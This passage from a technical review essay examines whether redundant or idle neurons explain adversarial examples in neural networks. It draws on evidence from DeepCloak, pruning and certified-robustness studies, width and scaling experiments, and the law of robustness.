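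Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who changed projected gradient descent to favour images with higher neuron coverage. The change made the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. One might expect the opposite if activating silent neurons were the easiest way to cause a wrong answer. However, the modified attack rewards activating harmless neurons as much as dangerous ones, and this extra goal competes with the goal of changing the label.

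All the simple coverage measures have a similar weakness, because they count neurons but ignore their outgoing weights. In a network of 1,000 neurons, an idle neuron like the one in the two-input classifier would change neuron coverage by only 0.1 percentage points, however large its outgoing weight.

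## What happens when neurons are removed

An attack may change a neuron a great deal without depending on it, so a better test is to remove the neuron and attack again. *DeepCloak*, from the same research group as the theory of Wang, Gao and Qi, is the most direct attempt at such a test. According to that theory, a single unneeded feature can ruin a classifier's robustness. If so, deleting the unneeded features from a trained network should restore its robustness.

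### Masking the features that change most

DeepCloak works on the last hidden layer, whose outputs g(x) the network turns directly into scores. It has four steps:

1. For each training image x, make an adversarial version x' with the fast gradient sign method.
2. Run both images through the network and record the features g(x) and g(x').
3. For each feature, add |g(x) − g(x')| to a running total.
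4. Set the features with the highest totals to zero for every future input, and leave all other weights as they are.

The running total is Zhang and colleagues' neuron sensitivity, except that they divide it by the number of images. The table shows results for an attack that moves each pixel by 10 brightness steps. The last hidden layer has 256 features in the first network, 640 in the second, 512 in the third and 200 in the fourth.

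| Network | Features set to zero | Adversarial accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 29.6% → 39.2% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| | 6% | 29.6% → 41.7% | 94.3% → 90.2% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.5% → 26.5% | 95.4% → 95.3% |
| | 10% | 25.5% → 29.7% | 95.4% → 94.6% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 23.6% → 24.4% | 93.6% → 93.6% |
| | 10% | 23.6% → 26.3% | 93.6% → 93.4% |
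| Small network, MNIST | 1% | 55.9% → 56.0% | 98.3% → 98.2% |
| | 10% | 55.9% → 58.4% | 98.3% → 98.1% |

The large gain in the first row is striking because it came from removing only two or three neurons, 1% of 256 features. But those neurons weren't redundant. Zeroing about 15 neurons in that network lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, whereas zeroing about 51 in the VGG network lowered it by 0.2. The VGG and MNIST features are much closer to redundant, and the gain from removing them was less than 3 points. So the large gain came from the network whose features were least redundant, which is roughly the reverse of what the redundancy claim predicts.

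DeepCloak's selection rule explains this, because it picks the features that an attack disturbs without checking whether the task needs them. To justify this choice, DeepCloak plots a comparison with zeroing the same share of features at random, but gives no numbers. The comparison can show that the choice of features matters, but not that the chosen features are surplus, since a feature that responds strongly to everything, including ordinary images, would also have a high total disturbance.

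### Attack images made for a different network

The attack in these tests takes a single step. A one-step attack overstated the resistance of Mądry and colleagues' network by about ten points, nearly as much as DeepCloak's best gain of 12.7 points, which came with 2% of the features masked. The tests may also have a worse problem. DeepCloak describes generating an adversarial version of every test image and then testing "all adversarial samples on each DNN model", which suggests that the same attack images were reused for the masked networks.

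Testing a masked network on old attack images can exaggerate the benefit of masking. Suppose that raising one pixel by a fixed amount moves the score 3 points towards the wrong label through feature A and 1 point away from it through feature B. The net effect is 2 points towards the wrong label, so the attacker raises the pixel. With A masked, the same attack image moves the score 1 point away from the wrong label, and the network looks resistant. But an attacker who recomputes the gradient lowers the pixel instead and gains 1 point. Masking therefore halves the attacker's gain from 2 points to 1, rather than eliminating it as the reused image suggests.

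Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, pruned ResNet56 and attacked it with images made from its own gradients, then with images made from the unpruned network. The pruned network did better than the original against the first set and better still against the second. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) also reports gains in robustness for pruned Inception and VGG16 networks, but the attack images came from a ResNet50, and the gains were less clear for the fast gradient sign method than for another attack.

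### Pruning networks trained in the ordinary way

Most pruning research aims to shrink networks and reduce the compute they need, and tests robustness only incidentally. Pruning usually removes individual weights, starting with the smallest, and then retrains the network. This is not the same as removing neurons. A neuron with 512 incoming weights still has about 51 after 90% are removed, and it still fires. Filter pruning, which removes a whole feature map at a time, comes closer to testing the claim that neurons are redundant.

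Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned weights from normally trained networks over many rounds, each time removing a third of the remaining weights and retraining. They measured accuracy under one-step attacks and the average size of the change DeepFool had to make to an image. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and steps towards the nearest boundary between labels, repeating until the label changes. Both measures rose at first as pruning went on, then fell. The DeepFool measure often began to fall before clean accuracy did.

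Removing nearly all the weights had mixed effects on the robustness of two networks compressed in earlier work. LeNet-5 with 99% of its weights removed had an accuracy of 67.9% under the one-step attack, compared with 78.9% for the full network, and the change DeepFool needed to fool it fell from 2.72 to 1.74. A smaller network, LeNet-300-100, became more robust to the one-step attack but less robust to DeepFool after losing 98% of its weights. Its one-step accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.2%, while the DeepFool distance fell from 1.39 to 1.11.

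Guo and colleagues also silenced neurons without removing weights, by adding an L1 penalty on neuron outputs during training. The table shows what share of the neurons feeding the last layer output zero, for three settings of each network on MNIST.

| Network | Neurons at zero | One-step accuracy | DeepFool distance | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 28.6% | 1.32 | 98.2% |
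| | 76% | 39.9% | 1.59 | 98.3% |
| | 95% | 21.0% | 1.14 | 98.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 73.9% | 2.78 | 99.1% |
| | 98% | 77.3% | 3.17 | 99.2% |
| | 99.6% | 67.4% | 2.08 | 99.1% |

Networks with more silent neurons were more robust to attack, up to a high proportion of silent neurons. We would expect the opposite if silent neurons mattered mainly because an attacker could activate them. The comparison is loose, since a neuron that is silent on one digit may fire on another, and the penalty also changes the active neurons.

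Other studies of ordinary networks disagree, according to a review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. They describe an unpublished 2018 experiment by Luyu Wang and colleagues in which pruned networks did worse than the originals against the fast gradient sign method, and neither kind withstood projected gradient descent. The two studies they count as favourable to pruning, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, both retrained the networks after pruning, and neither tested its networks against projected gradient descent.

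The favourable effects are also small. In Jordao and Pedrini's tests on CIFAR-10, removing filters raised accuracy against one-step attacks by 3.7 points in ResNet56 and 0.6 in MobileNetV2, but lowered it by 2.2 in VGG16. Removing both filters and layers from ResNet56 raised it by only 0.4 points, and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on images altered by changes such as blur and contrast. The pruned networks were trained for another 200 passes through the data, which could account for some of the gains. However, Jordao and Pedrini also report that removing a single filter without retraining could improve robustness while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point. This result is intriguing for the redundancy claim, but it was also measured using weak attacks.

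Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, made a stricter comparison by generating new adversarial examples for every pruned network, using its own weights. They tested three attacks, each at four strengths, across four kinds of network, nine pruning methods and seven compression rates, for 3,048 results. They found "sweet spots" where a smaller network was also favourable for robustness, and concluded that pruning and robustness "are not mutually exclusive". This is a much weaker claim than saying pruning removes the cause of adversarial examples, and they state explicitly that pruning isn't a defence.

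Three of the nine methods pruned weights at random. In a ResNet18 trained on a small subset of ImageNet, randomly removing seven-eighths of the weights, in stages with retraining, left a clean accuracy of 86.8%. Magnitude pruning, which removed the smallest weights across the whole network, gave the same accuracy. At that rate it hardly mattered which weights were removed, because retraining let the remaining ones take over. It mattered a lot when only 1 weight in 64 was left, with accuracy at 48.8% after random pruning and 82.4% after magnitude pruning. A pruned and retrained network is therefore partly a new network, so we can infer little from its robustness about the particular weights removed from the original.

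### Why having fewer weights might help

Even if pruning does make an ordinary network a few points harder to attack, redundancy is only one possible explanation.

The simplest alternative is that pruning makes the scores less sensitive to the input. Guo and colleagues start from a known guarantee. If the right label's score leads a rival's by m, and this lead can't change faster than L per unit of change to the input, then no change smaller than

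m / L

can put the rival ahead, at least within the region where L applies. With a lead of 2 and an L of 10, the image is safe from changes of size up to 0.2. If pruning cuts L to 5 and leaves the lead alone, the safe distance doubles. Guo and colleagues showed that an upper limit on L, calculated by multiplying the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, falls on average as more weights become zero. This holds for weights that the task needs as well as for those it doesn't. It is also a statement about an upper limit, and retraining may enlarge the surviving weights or shrink the lead, so it doesn't guarantee that a pruned network is safer.

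For linear classifiers, the effect of pruning depended on how the change to the input was measured. Under the maximum norm, the attacker's influence grows with the sum of the absolute weights, so removing many small weights makes attacks harder. Under the Euclidean norm, pruning gave no such benefit, and the distance needed for a successful attack shrank slightly after the first round. An improvement under one norm may therefore reflect only the arithmetic behind the linearity hypothesis.

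A second possibility is that pruning stops a network from memorising. Jordao and Pedrini favour this kind of explanation, and it would be consistent with Nakkiran's experiment on black and white images, in which a network became vulnerable to adversarial examples only as it fitted the wrong labels. But if so, pruning would help by limiting what the network can learn, whether or not the removed neurons were redundant.

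Pruning and retraining might also make the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Merkle and colleagues assumed that pruning doesn't do this. They may well be right, but a study that uses only a single one-step attack can't test that assumption.

### Attacks that never saw the pruned neurons

One can also reverse the order of the test by removing neurons first, making the attack on the pruned network, and then trying it on the full one. Such an attack can't have been built around the missing neurons. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind, intended to make adversarial training more efficient. The researchers used activity and gradients to score the importance of neurons in Pythia-1.4B, a language model, and pruned a copy of the model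 based on these scores. They then used the copy to search for strings of text that would cause wrong answers when added to an input.

Attacks crafted on a moderately pruned copy of a model still transferred to the full model. On a set of spam emails, they sometimes transferred better than attacks crafted on an unpruned copy. The suggested reason is that pruning removes noisy or irrelevant neurons, which gives the search for an attack a cleaner direction. Heavy pruning weakened the transfer considerably.

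This is some evidence against the part of the redundancy claim that attacks use redundant neurons. If attacks worked mainly through neurons that matter little to the task, removing those neurons from the copy should have weakened the attacks made with it, but moderate pruning sometimes strengthened them. The full model could still have other weaknesses involving the removed neurons. Text attacks on a language model may also differ from small pixel changes, so the experiment would be worth repeating on image classifiers.

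### Pruning networks trained to resist attack

Pruning an adversarially trained network is different because training has already penalised whatever the attacker could exploit. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 features that the researchers had made non-robust, so pruning would have had fewer such features left to remove. Research on pruning these networks usually aims to preserve their robustness rather than increase it.

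*Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 26 methods with this aim. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. The researchers ran AutoAttack on the methods whose code they could get to work, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of these methods. HYDRA (2020) learns which weights matter for accuracy under attack. HARP also learns how many weights to remove from each layer, and RADMM shrinks unimportant weights before deleting them.

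| Network and method | Before pruning | 90% of weights removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.5% |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 38.8% |
| ResNet18, RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 37.2% |
| VGG16, HARP | 45.1% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 42.8% | 43.8% | 35.6% |
| VGG16, RADMM | 41.6% | 39.9% | 31.3% |

Piras and colleagues report accuracy before and after pruning for five methods that remove single weights. Across two kinds of network and three pruning rates, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in 29 of 30 comparisons. When three of these methods were used to remove whole filters, it fell in all 18 comparisons. Removing half of a ResNet18's filters with HARP, for example, lowered its adversarial accuracy from 49.5% to 42.7%. If the removed parts had mostly helped the attacker, one would expect adversarial accuracy to rise.

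HARP's ResNet18 also gained about two points of clean accuracy at the 90% rate while losing four of adversarial accuracy, so it may simply have become more like an ordinary network during retraining. Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were more mixed. HARP raised ResNet18's adversarial accuracy there from 42.1% to 45.4% at the 90% rate. The researchers had trouble fitting several methods to SVHN and based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

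The benchmark also shows that the testing method can easily produce a gain of a few points. Piras and colleagues compared their AutoAttack figures with published results from projected gradient descent at the same or similar pruning rates, and the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. Jordao and Pedrini's largest gain from pruning was 4.3 points, measured with a weaker attack than either of these.

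### Choosing the weights more carefully

The pruning method itself might be at fault if it removes useful weights along with useless ones. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tried to improve how weights are selected. Methods such as HYDRA and HARP give each weight an importance score and keep the weights with the highest scores. These methods adjust the scores to lower the loss on attacked images while the weights stay fixed. A tiny change in the scores can swap many weights in or out, which makes the selection unstable.

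S2AP (score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning) deals with this in each round by first shifting the scores, within a small limit, in the direction that raises the loss most. It calculates the next update from the shifted scores and then undoes the shift. The scores tend to settle where small changes have little effect. S2AP applies the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation to the choice of which weights to keep instead of to their values.

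The table shows adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for HARP combined with S2AP.

| Network | Unpruned | 90% removed, no retraining | 90% removed, retrained | 99% removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 50.3% | 43.0% |
| VGG16 | 45.1% | 42.1% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 50.1% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 44.9% |

The third column is the most useful for judging the redundancy claim, because the only change there was the deletion of weights. ResNet18 and WideResNet resisted attack about equally well without nine-tenths of their weights. The differences of 0.2 and 0.7 points are no larger than the variation between runs. The method chose which weights to keep specifically for performance under attack, so if many of the others had made the network easier to attack, removing them should have produced a clear gain.

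The retrained networks slightly outperformed the unpruned ones, but they had 100 extra passes of adversarial training that the unpruned networks did not, with a technique that also makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. On ImageNet they did not outperform the unpruned network, and adversarial accuracy fell from 36.8% to 34.6% with 80% of the weights removed and to 25.6% with 90% removed.

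### How much surplus a robust network has

Adversarially trained networks seem to have less redundancy than ordinary ones. *HYDRA* reports that making a network sparser reduces an adversarially trained network's adversarial accuracy by a larger proportion than it reduces an ordinary network's clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) reports that pruning a large robust network works where training a network of the same reduced size from scratch fails, so weights that are unnecessary after training may have been useful during it.

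The retraining method also matters. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that compressing VGG16 tenfold reduced adversarial accuracy by at most 3.5% if the retraining was also adversarial. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), however, reports that fine-tuning after filter pruning made adversarial accuracy fall much faster than clean accuracy, and that adversarial fine-tuning didn't prevent this.

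In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) compared deliberate pruning with accidental damage. They adversarially trained a small network on MNIST, removed its smallest weights and retrained it. Then they imitated hardware faults by setting some of the remaining weights to zero at random, without retraining. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation for the attacked images. The attack is projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.3.

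| Weights pruned | Clean accuracy, no faults | Attacked, no faults | Attacked, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 91.2 ± 0.9% | 60.5 ± 29.5% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3 ± 1.5% | 71.1 ± 10.6% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3 ± 1.3% | 81.1 ± 4.7% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3 ± 1.3% | 79.0 ± 7.4% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6 ± 1.3% | 54.8 ± 17.8% |

Without faults, pruning up to 60% of the weights made no real difference to accuracy under attack. The faults did far more harm because they hit important weights as well as unimportant ones and the network could not adjust. The apparent protection against faults from moderate pruning in the last column could easily be chance, since there were five runs with spreads of up to 30 points.

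Dangarikar and Merkel also found that an adversarially trained network lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than an ordinary one. This fits the idea that robust networks rely on more of their weights. MNIST is an easy task, though, and a bigger network trained on harder images might behave differently.

### When pruning makes robustness easier to prove

Pruning has had its clearest successes in certified robustness, where a verifier has to prove that no change to an image within a set limit can alter the network's answer. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) pruned a seven-layer network trained on one-step adversarial examples. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a limit of 2/255.

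| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| 3% of weights kept | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |
| 35% of channels kept | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 s |

Verified accuracy rose by more than 20 points while adversarial accuracy fell by 13 or more. These changes are compatible because a verifier can fail to prove that a safe image is safe, and an attack can fail on an unsafe one. The true share of safe images therefore lies between the two figures, from 1.5% to 68.6% for the unpruned network and from 23.5% to 55.4% for the first pruned one. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which of the two is more robust.

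Verification is harder when a network has unstable neurons, whose input to the ReLU can be positive or negative depending on which allowed change the attacker makes. The verifier can treat the two cases separately, but k unstable neurons give up to 2ᵏ combinations, and Li and colleagues stopped it after 300 seconds per image. Otherwise it bounds each ReLU with straight lines, which allow values that the neuron can't take. Pruning generally reduced the share of unstable neurons, which made both methods easier. With no unstable neurons left, the network would be a plain weighted sum near each image, and Li and colleagues think this loss of flexibility explains the lower clean accuracy.

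Redundant neurons can make a proof harder without making an attack any easier. Take the pair of exact copies from earlier, whose outgoing weights of 5 and −5 cancel. One common way of calculating limits, interval bound propagation, tracks each neuron's range separately:

possible shift in a total = the sum of |weight| × (possible shift in each input to it)

If each copy can shift by 0.1, the formula allows the score to shift by 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1, although the true shift is zero. Deleting the pair removes this false uncertainty, so verified accuracy can go up even though the network computes the same function and has the same adversarial examples.

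Certified training, which trains the network to keep such calculated limits narrow, gave better results. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best pruned network had a clean accuracy of 62.2% and a verified accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 54.1% and 43.0% for the unpruned one. This is the most favourable evidence for pruning, since a proof doesn't depend on the skill of an attacker. The unpruned network may be safe on some images where the proof failed, but the total can't exceed the 54.1% of images it classifies correctly. Pruning could have helped by narrowing the limits during training, so that the network had to give up less accuracy to satisfy them.

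Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, also blame surplus weights for making proofs loose and slow. They score each neuron by how stable it is and how much its output varies when the input changes, then remove those with low scores. This improved certification against brightness and contrast changes for a network that locates key points in images. These changes are large and visible, so the result is weak evidence about small pixel attacks.

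### What a fair test would hold fixed

A test of the redundancy claim would have to use ordinary data alone to choose which neurons to remove. If the experimenter picks them by their response to attacks, as DeepCloak does, an improvement in robustness shows only that the attacks worked through them. The test should also exclude neurons that are provably redundant for every input, because removing those can't change the network's output.

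A test of whether removing neurons makes a network more robust should leave the remaining weights unchanged. If the pruned network has to be retrained, the unpruned network should get the same amount of retraining on the same kind of images. Accuracy on unperturbed images should also stay level. It is safest to compare the networks on images that both classify correctly, because a network that now misclassifies the difficult images may look more robust on those it still gets right.

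Overall sensitivity is harder to control for, because deleting any neuron with large weights may make the scores respond less to the pixels. For comparison, the experimenter could remove an equally large group of neurons from the same layer, with similar incoming and outgoing weights, that are active on ordinary images but that other neurons can replace. If the idle neurons make the network especially vulnerable, removing them should help more than removing this second group. Each network also needs its own attack, made with full knowledge of the pruning and run for many steps at several limits on the size of the image change. One limit isn't enough, because in the benchmark HARP's networks came out ahead under small changes and HYDRA's under large ones.

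None of these experiments meets all of the conditions. S2AP's networks before retraining come close on attack strength and frozen weights, but the method removed weights instead of neurons and started from networks that were already robust. Suri and Evans removed neurons from ordinary networks and found no useful gain, but they only removed them from the last hidden layer. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies almost no images correctly under a strong attack at 8/255. If idle neurons were its main weakness, deleting them should raise that accuracy by tens of points, and a rise of two or three points would leave most of the problem unexplained.

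## Whether larger networks are easier to fool

Adding neurons tests the redundancy claim in the opposite direction from pruning. Casper and colleagues found that widening a network gives it many more prunable neurons. If surplus neurons caused adversarial examples, then across many separately trained networks, the larger of two equally accurate ones should usually be easier to fool. There can be exceptions, since widening a network by copying its neurons doesn't change any of its answers.

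### Controllers with more unsafe inputs

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found what the claim predicts. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In one task, a game called Jumping World, the network moves a dot across a grid while sensors detect obstacles in neighbouring cells. In the other, it steers a wheeled robot using 15 distance readings and no map. An input counts as adversarial if the network's action breaks a safety rule, such as the rule against moving towards a detected obstacle.

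Corsi and colleagues used a verifier instead of attacking the networks. The verifier divides the possible inputs into small boxes and tries to prove each box safe or unsafe. The adversarial rate is the percentage of the input range that is unsafe. The table gives the average rate for the four best networks of each size.

| Hidden layers × neurons in each | Hidden neurons | Jumping World | Robot navigation |
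|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 64 | 0.09 ± 0.04% | 1.69 ± 1.35% |
| 4 × 128 | 512 | 0.12 ± 0.01% | 2.14 ± 1.03% |
| 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 0.17 ± 0.03% | 2.52 ± 1.58% |
| 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 0.20 ± 0.03% | 4.59 ± 0.73% |

The researchers kept only networks that passed a 95% performance threshold, so the comparison is close to one at equal accuracy. (The neuron totals here come from multiplying out the layer sizes. The paper's text gives a range of 32 to 528, which doesn't match them.)

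The trend in Jumping World is fairly clear, although the rate only doubled while the number of neurons grew 24-fold. In robot navigation, the spreads for the three smaller sizes overlap heavily. Five navigation networks that differed only in their random seed had rates from 0.8% to 2.8%, a wider range than the averages for those three sizes cover. The larger networks were also mostly deeper, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more neurons from that of more layers.

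Another result fits the idea of accidental surplus logic. Corsi and colleagues found that the robot collided in 17% to 21% of runs when it started near its own network's adversarial inputs, but in only 1% to 3% when it started near those of a different network. The weaknesses were specific to each network, as expected if they came from neurons that training had left in an arbitrary state. But any other accident of training would produce the same pattern, and nobody checked which neurons were responsible.

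### Wider image classifiers under checked attacks

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, found the opposite for image classifiers. They used ordinary training for a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each in ten widths from narrow to very wide, with the depth fixed. They then attacked the networks on 1,000 test images using projected gradient descent, with a series of limits on the Euclidean size of the perturbation. In all three families, the widest networks made far fewer errors under attack than the narrowest.

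Earlier studies had contradicted each other on this point, and Gupta and colleagues suspected that failed attacks explained the disagreement. A wide network might look robust only because the attack relied on misleading gradients, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Gupta and colleagues repeated the tests with AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradients, and found the same trend. They also used a software package to check the attacks for six known signs of failure and found none. These checks address the most obvious objection, although an attack designed for these networks might still work better.

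They then estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The upper limit they calculated from the weights was too loose to show any benefit from width. But the steepest slope they could find near the test images was lower in networks that resisted attack better, at least for the fully connected networks and the ResNets.

Clean accuracy also rose with width, so the networks being compared weren't quite equally accurate. That difference can't explain the whole effect, because the smaller networks classified clean images almost as well as the larger ones.

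The two studies may have reached conflicting results because they tested different inputs. Gupta and colleagues looked for errors close to real images, whereas the verifier in the reinforcement-learning study covered the whole range of inputs, including combinations that might never occur in training. The verifier would more readily detect neurons that cause errors only on unfamiliar inputs. Gupta and colleagues' approach is more relevant to explaining adversarial examples, which lie very close to ordinary inputs.

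### Size with and without adversarial training

Results for language models are less consistent. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) into text classifiers. They attacked the classifiers by adding ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to each text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, which removes most of the effect of differences in ordinary accuracy.

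On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the 12-billion-parameter one. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for three reward models, which score the quality of a text. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally harder to fool than the 1-billion and 8-billion ones, but inserting sentences worked better as the models grew.

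*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much clearer trend, with each tenfold increase in parameters lowering the attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points. But that rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and altered images, not optimised attacks, so it has little bearing on the redundancy claim.

Adversarial training makes the benefit of size clearer. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of resistance, though they used more compute because each example costs more to process. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on Pythia classifiers and estimated how the compute needed to push attack success below 10% depends on the number of parameters N:

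compute needed ∝ N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

A model ten times larger therefore needed only about four times as much compute. The training recipe varied with model size in these data, so the exponent is only a rough guide.

For images, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They described the resulting loss with the formula

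loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. Nothing in the formula allows extra parameters to do harm, and yet it predicted the loss accurately on two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out of the fit. If surplus neurons had made the large networks noticeably more fragile, the formula should have failed.

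A larger network can still be easier to fool than a smaller one if it has had less training. With the same amount of training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for an earlier one with 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more images. Someone who compared only these two networks might attribute the difference to the extra neurons, when it came from the data.

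Larger networks won't take accuracy on attacked images to 100% either. The best network in the study reached 73.7%, and the fitted formula levels off near 90% however large the network and data set become. Part of the shortfall comes from invalid images. Of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. The exact count is uncertain because it depends on the judgment of three members of the research team and GPT-4.

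### The law of robustness

There is also a theoretical reason to expect small networks to be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a function with p parameters that fits n noisy data points, each made up of d numbers. They proved that its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

√(nd / p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the function fits the noise. A function with few parameters has to be steep somewhere, so its answer can change over a short distance.

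The proof idea is easiest to see when every label is 1 or −1 at random. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all random inputs, so it can't be close to 1 on many of them and close to −1 on many others. For one particular function whose steepness is at most L, at least one of the two labels is therefore hard to match, with a chance of at most about exp(−d/L²) per point. The chance that the function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

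A network with p parameters can represent many functions, but only about exp(p) of them differ enough to matter. The chance that any of them fits the data is then at most about

exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is 153.6 million. The table shows what the law would require at different sizes, with the omitted factors set to 1.

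| Parameters | nd / p | Minimum steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 3,072 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 102 | 10 |
| 11 million (about the size of ResNet18) | 14 | 3.7 |
| 79 million | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

The law uses a scale on which a typical input has a length of about 1. With a steepness of 55, the output can fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/55, or about 2% of the input's length. With a steepness of 1, the same fall takes a distance of 1.

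Fitting the labels of n training examples takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the dimension of the input. The parameters that seem surplus for fitting the training data may therefore be needed to fit it without steep slopes, which is nearly the reverse of the redundancy claim.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters can be enough to fit the data smoothly. One can put a smooth bump on every training point, as high as that point's label, and add the bumps together. The sum takes n(d + 1) numbers to describe, because each point needs d coordinates and a label. It fits the data perfectly and is never steep, but it is zero away from the training points, so it would be useless on most new images.

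### What the law assumes

The proof relies on three conditions, and none of them clearly holds for photographs.

First, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that slowly changing functions are nearly constant on almost all inputs. It holds, for instance, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension, and they cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had the same effective dimension, nd would be 2 million. An ordinary ResNet18 has more than five times that many parameters and is still easy to fool.

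Second, the labels must contain some noise, and the network must fit the training data so closely that its error falls below the noise level. The law therefore doesn't apply to a network that stops training early enough. Nakkiran's network for black and white images, for example, became fragile only as it fit the wrong labels. For data sets with mostly correct labels, Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the hardest part of the task as the noise.

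Third, the network's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters can't be enormous. This is the least troublesome condition in practice.

The required size depends heavily on the first condition. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows inputs with more frequent extreme values. The original bound then holds only if the number of parameters isn't too large compared with the number of data points. Beyond that, the guaranteed minimum steepness drops to about n√d / p. For CIFAR-10, this bound reaches 1 at about 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition. One of its bounds, as Peter describes it, is about √(n/p), which barely constrains a network with more parameters than training images.

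Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a network needs roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters. That is closer to the results than the old rule of one parameter per data point. But Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and an effective dimension chosen from such a wide range could fit many results.

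Even where the conditions hold, the law sets only a minimum size for a smooth network. A large network can be smooth, but the law doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth solution. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One kind became robust once it had about nd parameters. The other, which has random hidden neurons and trains only the output weights, stayed fragile at every size. So the law doesn't exclude a large network full of dangerous idle neurons. But it implies that cutting a network down to the bare minimum for fitting its data wouldn't make it robust, at least for data that meet the conditions.

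### Adversarial examples without any learned logic

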